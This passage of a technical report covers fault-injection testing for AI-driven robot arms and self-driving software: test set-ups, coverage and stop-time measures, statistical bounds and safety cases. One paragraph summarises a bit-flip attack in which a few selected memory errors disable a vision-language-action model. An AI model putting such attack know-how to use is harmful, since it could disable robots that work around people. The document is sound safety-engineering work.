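| Real controllers wired to a simulated machine | The controllers, their software and some of the wiring | Real timing and repeatable faults | The motors, brakes and people are simulated |
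| Physical trial | Everything except the person, whom a dummy replaces | Real forces and stopping distances | Slow, and some faults would damage the robot |

Engineers call the middle arrangement hardware-in-the-loop testing. A simulator calculates where the arm would be and sends the controllers the signals its sensors would produce. This works well for testing late commands and crashed software, because the timing is real and a severe fault can't make a real arm hit anything.

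Wen and Tan tested their two-channel emergency stop with real controllers, using lamps in place of a machine. They disconnected wires by hand to imitate broken wiring and typed commands to imitate internal faults such as corrupted memory. The commands set the controller's fault flag directly, so they can show that the controller reacts once it has flagged a fault. They can't show that its checks would detect corrupted memory, because testing that requires corrupting the memory itself.

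Physical trials are usually few. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) sets out eight scenarios for a humanoid that carries cubes, with 20 to 30 trials each where resources allow. They include a person entering while the robot walks, an emergency stop mid-walk, a lost radio connection and false alarms.

Jo and colleagues locked only two joints on a real arm, partly because locking the others could have damaged it. With either joint locked, π0.5 failed every trial. In simulation, it had succeeded in at least 85% of runs with the same-numbered joints locked. The arms and tasks differed, so the gap doesn't measure the simulator's error, but it is a good reason not to apply simulated success rates to a real robot. A sensible approach is to search for dangerous cases in simulation, use real controllers to repeat those that depend on timing, and try the worst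 ones on the physical arm.

### Detection coverage, time to safe state and false stops

Detection coverage is the share of dangerous faults that the system detects. ISO 13849-1 calls it diagnostic coverage and weights each fault by how often it occurs:

coverage = rate of detected dangerous faults / rate of all dangerous faults

If the example arm's camera freezes eight times in 100,000 hours and the system always detects it, but the brake wears out twice and the system never detects it, coverage is 80% because the system detects eight of the ten failures. Counting kinds of fault instead would give 50%. Wen and Tan put the coverage of their two channels at 96% and 93%, but they derived these figures from typical values in the standard, not from the share of injected faults their system detected.

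Time to safe state runs from the start of the fault until the machine reaches a condition it can safely hold. The slowest result matters more than the average, because an arm that stops in 0.3 s in 99 tests and takes 3 s in one still averages 0.33 s. Feng and colleagues would also measure how often a robot's fallback routines succeed after an injected fault. The humanoid trial plan combines high-speed video with controller logs on a shared clock, which shows how much of the delay comes from detection, communication and braking. It also labels every number as specified, configured or measured, so readers can't mistake a data sheet value for a test result.

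The false-stop rate is the number of stops per hour with no fault or danger present, or the share of harmless runs that the system interrupts. An arm that never moved would do perfectly on the other two measures, so every test needs harmless runs for comparison. For each of three staged hazards, *WAtcher* tested a real arm in 20 layouts with the hazard and 20 without it. It counted a false alarm for each harmless layout in which the monitor rejected at least one action. Even if there were no false alarms in 20 harmless layouts, that would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of 14%. If the same rate applied to handovers, the example arm would stop needlessly about eight times an hour.

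*Physical AI* (2026), another survey with the same main title, adds that measurements become safety evidence only when they are tied to the robot's physical response. A logged stop request from the controller doesn't show that the arm stopped. The record should therefore include the policy's proposed action, the command that reached the motors and the motion that followed.

### A test plan for the example arm

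In this plan, the arm hands a wrench to a dummy with force sensors in its hand, chest and face. The hand moves at 1 m/s unless the table lists another speed. Harm means exceeding a contact limit, such as 280 N for a blow to the hand or 140 N for clamping it. The safeguard fails if it misses a required result, even if the arm touches nothing.

| Fault | Where and when it enters | Duration | Required result |
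|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen camera | In the camera driver, in some runs while the hand moves and in others while it waits | 2 s | A moving arm stops within 0.4 s and 30 cm; a waiting arm stays still |
| Delayed command | Between the policy and the motion controller, as the hand approaches the dummy | Every command is 0.3 s late for 2 s | The arm stops within 0.45 s and 35 cm |
| Worn brake | In the brake, which has half its normal force before the run begins | The whole run | A brake check detects the wear, and the arm doesn't start |
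| Broken stop wire | In one channel of the emergency stop circuit, while the hand moves | Until repair | The arm stops within 0.3 s and 20 cm and can't restart |

The limit for the frozen camera allows 0.1 s for the next image to reveal the fault and 0.3 s to stop. The limit for delayed commands assumes the controller triggers a stop after 0.15 s without a fresh command.

If the brake check misses the wear, the arm takes 0.4 s to brake instead of 0.2 s. A person walking toward it would then have to be at least 1.1 m away when the stop begins, instead of 0.68 m. A scanner set for an unworn brake would trigger the stop when the person was already 42 cm too close.

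A frozen camera is hardest to detect while the arm is waiting, because comparing images with the arm's motion only works when the arm is moving. If the arm starts moving after the dummy's hand has entered the handover zone, the designers need another check, such as an image counter set by the sensor.

Cutting the stop wire is the easy version of that test, because losing current stops the arm. Engineers should also join the two wires so that current keeps flowing when someone presses the button. The other channel then has to stop the arm, and the disagreement has to prevent a restart.

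### Random and guided search in DriveFI

In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Jha, Banerjee and colleagues introduced DriveFI, which injected faults into self-driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu in simulated traffic. They first ran 5,000 random injections over several weeks, and none caused a safety hazard. About 2% of the single-bit errors led to a wrong driving command, but the car recovered every time. Another 7% of injections crashed or froze the software, failures the researchers expected a backup system to handle.

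They give three reasons for this resilience. The software recalculates its output many times a second, so a correct value soon replaces a wrong one. Filters smooth out sudden jumps. And in most scenes the car has enough room for a brief error to do no harm.

The researchers then used a guided search based on the car's safety margin:

safety margin = distance to the nearest obstacle − stopping distance

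The researchers looked for faults that would reduce a positive margin to zero or below. A statistical model, trained on runs with and without faults, predicted how each fault would affect the car's motion. Simulating all 98,400 faults on their list would have taken 615 days, but the model picked out 561 of them in less than four hours. In simulation, 460 of those 561 caused hazards, all in 68 of 7,200 scenes.

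In one example, another car changes lanes and cuts the safety margin from 20 m to 2 m. A fault then raises the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car can no longer brake in time. With the original 20 m margin, the same brief fault would probably have been harmless.

The comparison makes random testing look somewhat worse than it is. If the 5,000 random injections had been drawn evenly from the list of 98,400 faults, at least 460 of which were hazardous, they should have caused about 23 hazards. Finding none suggests that many of the random faults were milder, such as single wrong bits, while the faults on the list set the software's outputs to extreme values. Guided search still has a large advantage, because the known hazards were concentrated in 1% of the scenes. But it can't estimate how often faults cause harm. The share of selected faults that caused hazards, 82%, measures only the model's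 accuracy.

Robot policies show a similar contrast between random and deliberate faults. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that 300 random bit errors in a model's memory were harmless, but three selected errors cut its simulated success rate from 88% to zero. Against models that generate actions by flow matching, the attack needed roughly 100 to 300 selected errors. Random fault tests therefore provide little evidence about how a model would withstand a deliberate attack.

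Injected faults may not represent accidental ones well. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports more than three million simulator hours of faults injected into the individual logic gates of a graphics processor. Single-bit errors were a minority of the resulting bit errors, so a test that flips one bit at a time would leave out most of them.

### Injecting faults into robot policies

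*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLAs with 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths. It compared each disturbed run with an undisturbed run of the same task from the same starting conditions. Across 93,800 simulated runs, success rates fell from 79–97%, depending on the model, to 40–63%.

In every model, late commands lowered the success rate more than lost ones did. On average across the three fault strengths, the models kept 48% of their normal success rate when commands were late and 70% when some were lost. With a delay of five steps, or 0.25 s at the simulator's usual rate, they kept 16% to 45%. This is probably because a lost command makes the arm pause for one step, while a late one moves it according to an outdated view.

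Mild tests can miss a severe weakness. When Chen and colleagues removed all joint data, three models almost never succeeded, while the other four did about as well as they had with only a tenth of it missing.

Besides the arm-position tests described earlier, Cui and colleagues changed other parts of the robot's set-up, such as the camera's mounting, its alignment with the arm and the strength of the motors' response. They ran 881,500 simulated episodes and confirmed that each altered task was still possible. Average success fell from 93% to 77% at the third of five severity levels and to 51% at the fifth. Extra training on altered images raised one model's success with a tilted camera from 70% to 87%, but hardly affected its success when the fault left the images unchanged.

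Jo and colleagues found that locking a joint cut the π0.5 policy's average success from 97% to 48%. Success ranged from zero to 87% depending on the joint, so the average can be misleading. Very stiff joints also reduced average success, to 55%, although the arm could still reach every position it needed. Adding a module that corrected the policy's movements raised success with a locked joint to 55% in simulation, and the real arm completed most of its trials with the module. Whether this makes the robot safer depends on whether it should keep moving with a broken joint.

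Joy's experiment shows most clearly why success rates don't measure safety. Two faults each reduced success to zero, but only one caused unsafe behaviour. When Joy corrupted the language model's written plans, ordinary software rejected each plan and the arm stayed still, so it completed none of 15 tasks. When Joy shifted the targets out of reach, the arm again completed none of 15 tasks, but the safety monitor recorded violations of the permitted workspace.

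Joy also ran a simple scripted planner through the same tests. Excluding the tests with corrupted plans, which the scripted planner never had to read, both planners succeeded in the same 33 of 60 runs. The language model therefore did not cause the other 27 failures, which could have looked like planning errors without the comparison.

### What 300 harmless injections prove

Suppose engineers freeze the example arm's camera 300 times under varied conditions and the arm never harms the dummy. If each freeze had a probability p of causing harm, the chance of 300 harmless results would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper bound on p, with 95% confidence, is the value that makes this chance 5%:

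(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

The tests therefore show that a freeze causes harm at most about 1% of the time. A quick approximation for any large number of harmless tests, n, is 3/n. If the camera freezes once in 10,000 hours, the harm from freezes is at most

0.01 × 1/10,000 = 0.000001 per hour

or one injury in a million hours.

| Harmless injections | Highest likely harm per freeze | Harm from freezes, at most |
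|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Once in 105,000 hours |
| 300 | 1% | Once in 1 million hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Once in 10 million hours |

At one freeze in 10,000 hours, 300 freezes would take 3 million hours to occur naturally. The arm would have to run that long without injury to support the same bound directly. Injection avoids this wait, but the result then depends on knowing how often the camera freezes. If the only evidence is one freeze in 10,000 hours of use, the true freeze rate, and with it the rate of harm, could be nearly five times higher.

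The injections also have to be representative. If the worker leans over the bench in 5% of handovers and the tests never include this, up to 5% of freezes could cause harm even if every test passes.

Repeating one simulated scene 300 times doesn't produce 300 independent tests. In Joy's tests with unreachable targets, all five runs in each group ended with the same placement error because the simulator and the language model's settings were deterministic, so each group provided no more evidence than a single run.

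If one of the 300 injections causes harm, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%. After fixing the problem, the engineers need 300 new tests of the corrected system, because replacing only the failed test would eventually make almost any system look safe.

### What the figure leaves out

The bound of one injury in a million hours covers only injuries caused by frozen cameras. If 20 kinds of fault each had the same bound, together they could cause up to 20 injuries in a million hours. Faults that nobody listed would add an unknown number.

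Faults can also combine. The example arm travels 30 cm before it stops if its camera freezes, and the same distance if a worn brake slows a normal stop. With both faults it travels 40 cm, so a stationary worker 35 cm away would be safe from either fault alone but not from both. Testing every pair of Chen and colleagues' 22 disturbances 300 times would require 69,300 runs for each model at a single strength.

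Some accidents, such as the Uber crash in Tempe or a gentle pour of bleach into acid, involve no fault that engineers could inject. To find such failures, engineers have to test the system in hazardous situations with its equipment working.

Models of harm can be badly wrong. Nguyen and colleagues predicted how much damage a robot arm would do if it dropped an object along each of four paths. They multiplied the chance of hitting each nearby item by a severity score, then checked the predictions with 60 simulated runs per path, about 15 of which included a drop. The simulated damage was close to the prediction for two paths, but about 10 and 13 times higher than predicted for the other two. The path with the best predicted balance of safety and efficiency did the most damage. Some of the difference may be chance, since there were so few drops per path, and results on a real robot could also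 differ from the simulation.

A software update can also invalidate the result. A retrained policy may respond differently to a frozen image even if it performs its normal tasks better. Engineers can rerun simulated injections overnight, but they also need to repeat enough physical trials to confirm that the simulation still matches the arm.

### Hidden faults and the time between tests

Unlike a broken stop wire, a button contact that has jammed closed stays hidden until someone presses the button and nothing happens. The longer the emergency stop goes unused, the more likely it is to have such a fault.

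Let λ be the rate of hidden faults and T the time between tests that find and repair them. At a time t after a test, the probability that the stop is broken is about λt, as long as this is small. It rises from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, so the average is

average unavailability = λT/2

The table shows how the test interval affects a stop that develops a hidden fault once in 100,000 hours. The last column assumes 1,000 arms, each running 2,000 hours and needing one emergency stop a year.

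| Test interval | Average unavailability | Failed emergency stops among 1,000 arms |
|---|---|---|
| One year (2,000 working hours) | 1% | 10 a year |
| One week (40 working hours) | 0.02% | 1 in 5 years |
| One day (8 working hours) | 0.004% | 1 in 25 years |

A second channel helps, but less so when some faults disable both channels. If two independent channels both had to fail and engineers tested them once a year, average unavailability would be (λT)²/3, or about 0.013%. If a tenth of the faults disabled both channels at once, it would be about 0.11%. Wen and Tan note that their chosen redundant design category, which tolerates any single fault, can still fail when undetected faults accumulate.

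The test has to exercise the whole path from the button to the motors. Suppose a weekly test checks the button and the safety controller but not the final power switch, where a tenth of the faults occur. Those faults could accumulate over the arm's ten-year life. The stop could then be unavailable 1% of the time on average, about the same as with a complete test once a year. Pressing the button while the arm moves slowly in an empty area, and measuring how far it travels before stopping, is a better test than checking that a warning light comes on.

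### Accident-free operation and safety cases

Accident-free operation has a major advantage over injection because it includes faults, combinations and bad decisions that nobody thought to test, but it takes a very long time. Jackson and colleagues cite an estimate that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill fewer people per mile than human drivers, who cause about one death in 100 million miles. When Jackson and colleagues wrote in 2021, Waymo had reported 20 million miles. They add that any change to the code invalidates the statistics.

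A long record also provides little evidence about conditions the machine never encountered. The Digit robots, for example, worked behind barriers, so their record can't show much about how they would perform without them. If nobody ever needed the emergency stop, a clean record doesn't show whether the stop works.

A safety case is a structured argument that a machine is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. For the example arm, one claim might be that frozen cameras injure workers less than once in a million hours. Supporting that claim would require maintenance records showing how often cameras freeze, results from the 300 injections showing how rarely a freeze causes harm, physical trials confirming the simulated stopping distances, and software records showing that the tested version is the one in use. Other parts of the case would cover worn brakes, hidden faults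 and dangerous decisions.

Jackson and colleagues point out that engineers already rely on such arguments for skyscrapers, since each design is unique and nobody can test a building until it falls. A UK government standard requires safety cases for critical systems such as nuclear power plants. Unlike a count of miles, a safety case can use knowledge of how the machine works and focus tests on its weakest parts. Jackson and colleagues concede that a safety case lacks the scientific basis of statistical testing, because its strength depends on how well it convinces experts.

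A bad argument can convince experts, especially if it contains precise numbers, such as the unjustified probability of four in a billion in AECL's analysis of the Therac-25. An injection test that put the turntable in the wrong position for the beam could have shown that no independent interlock would stop the treatment.
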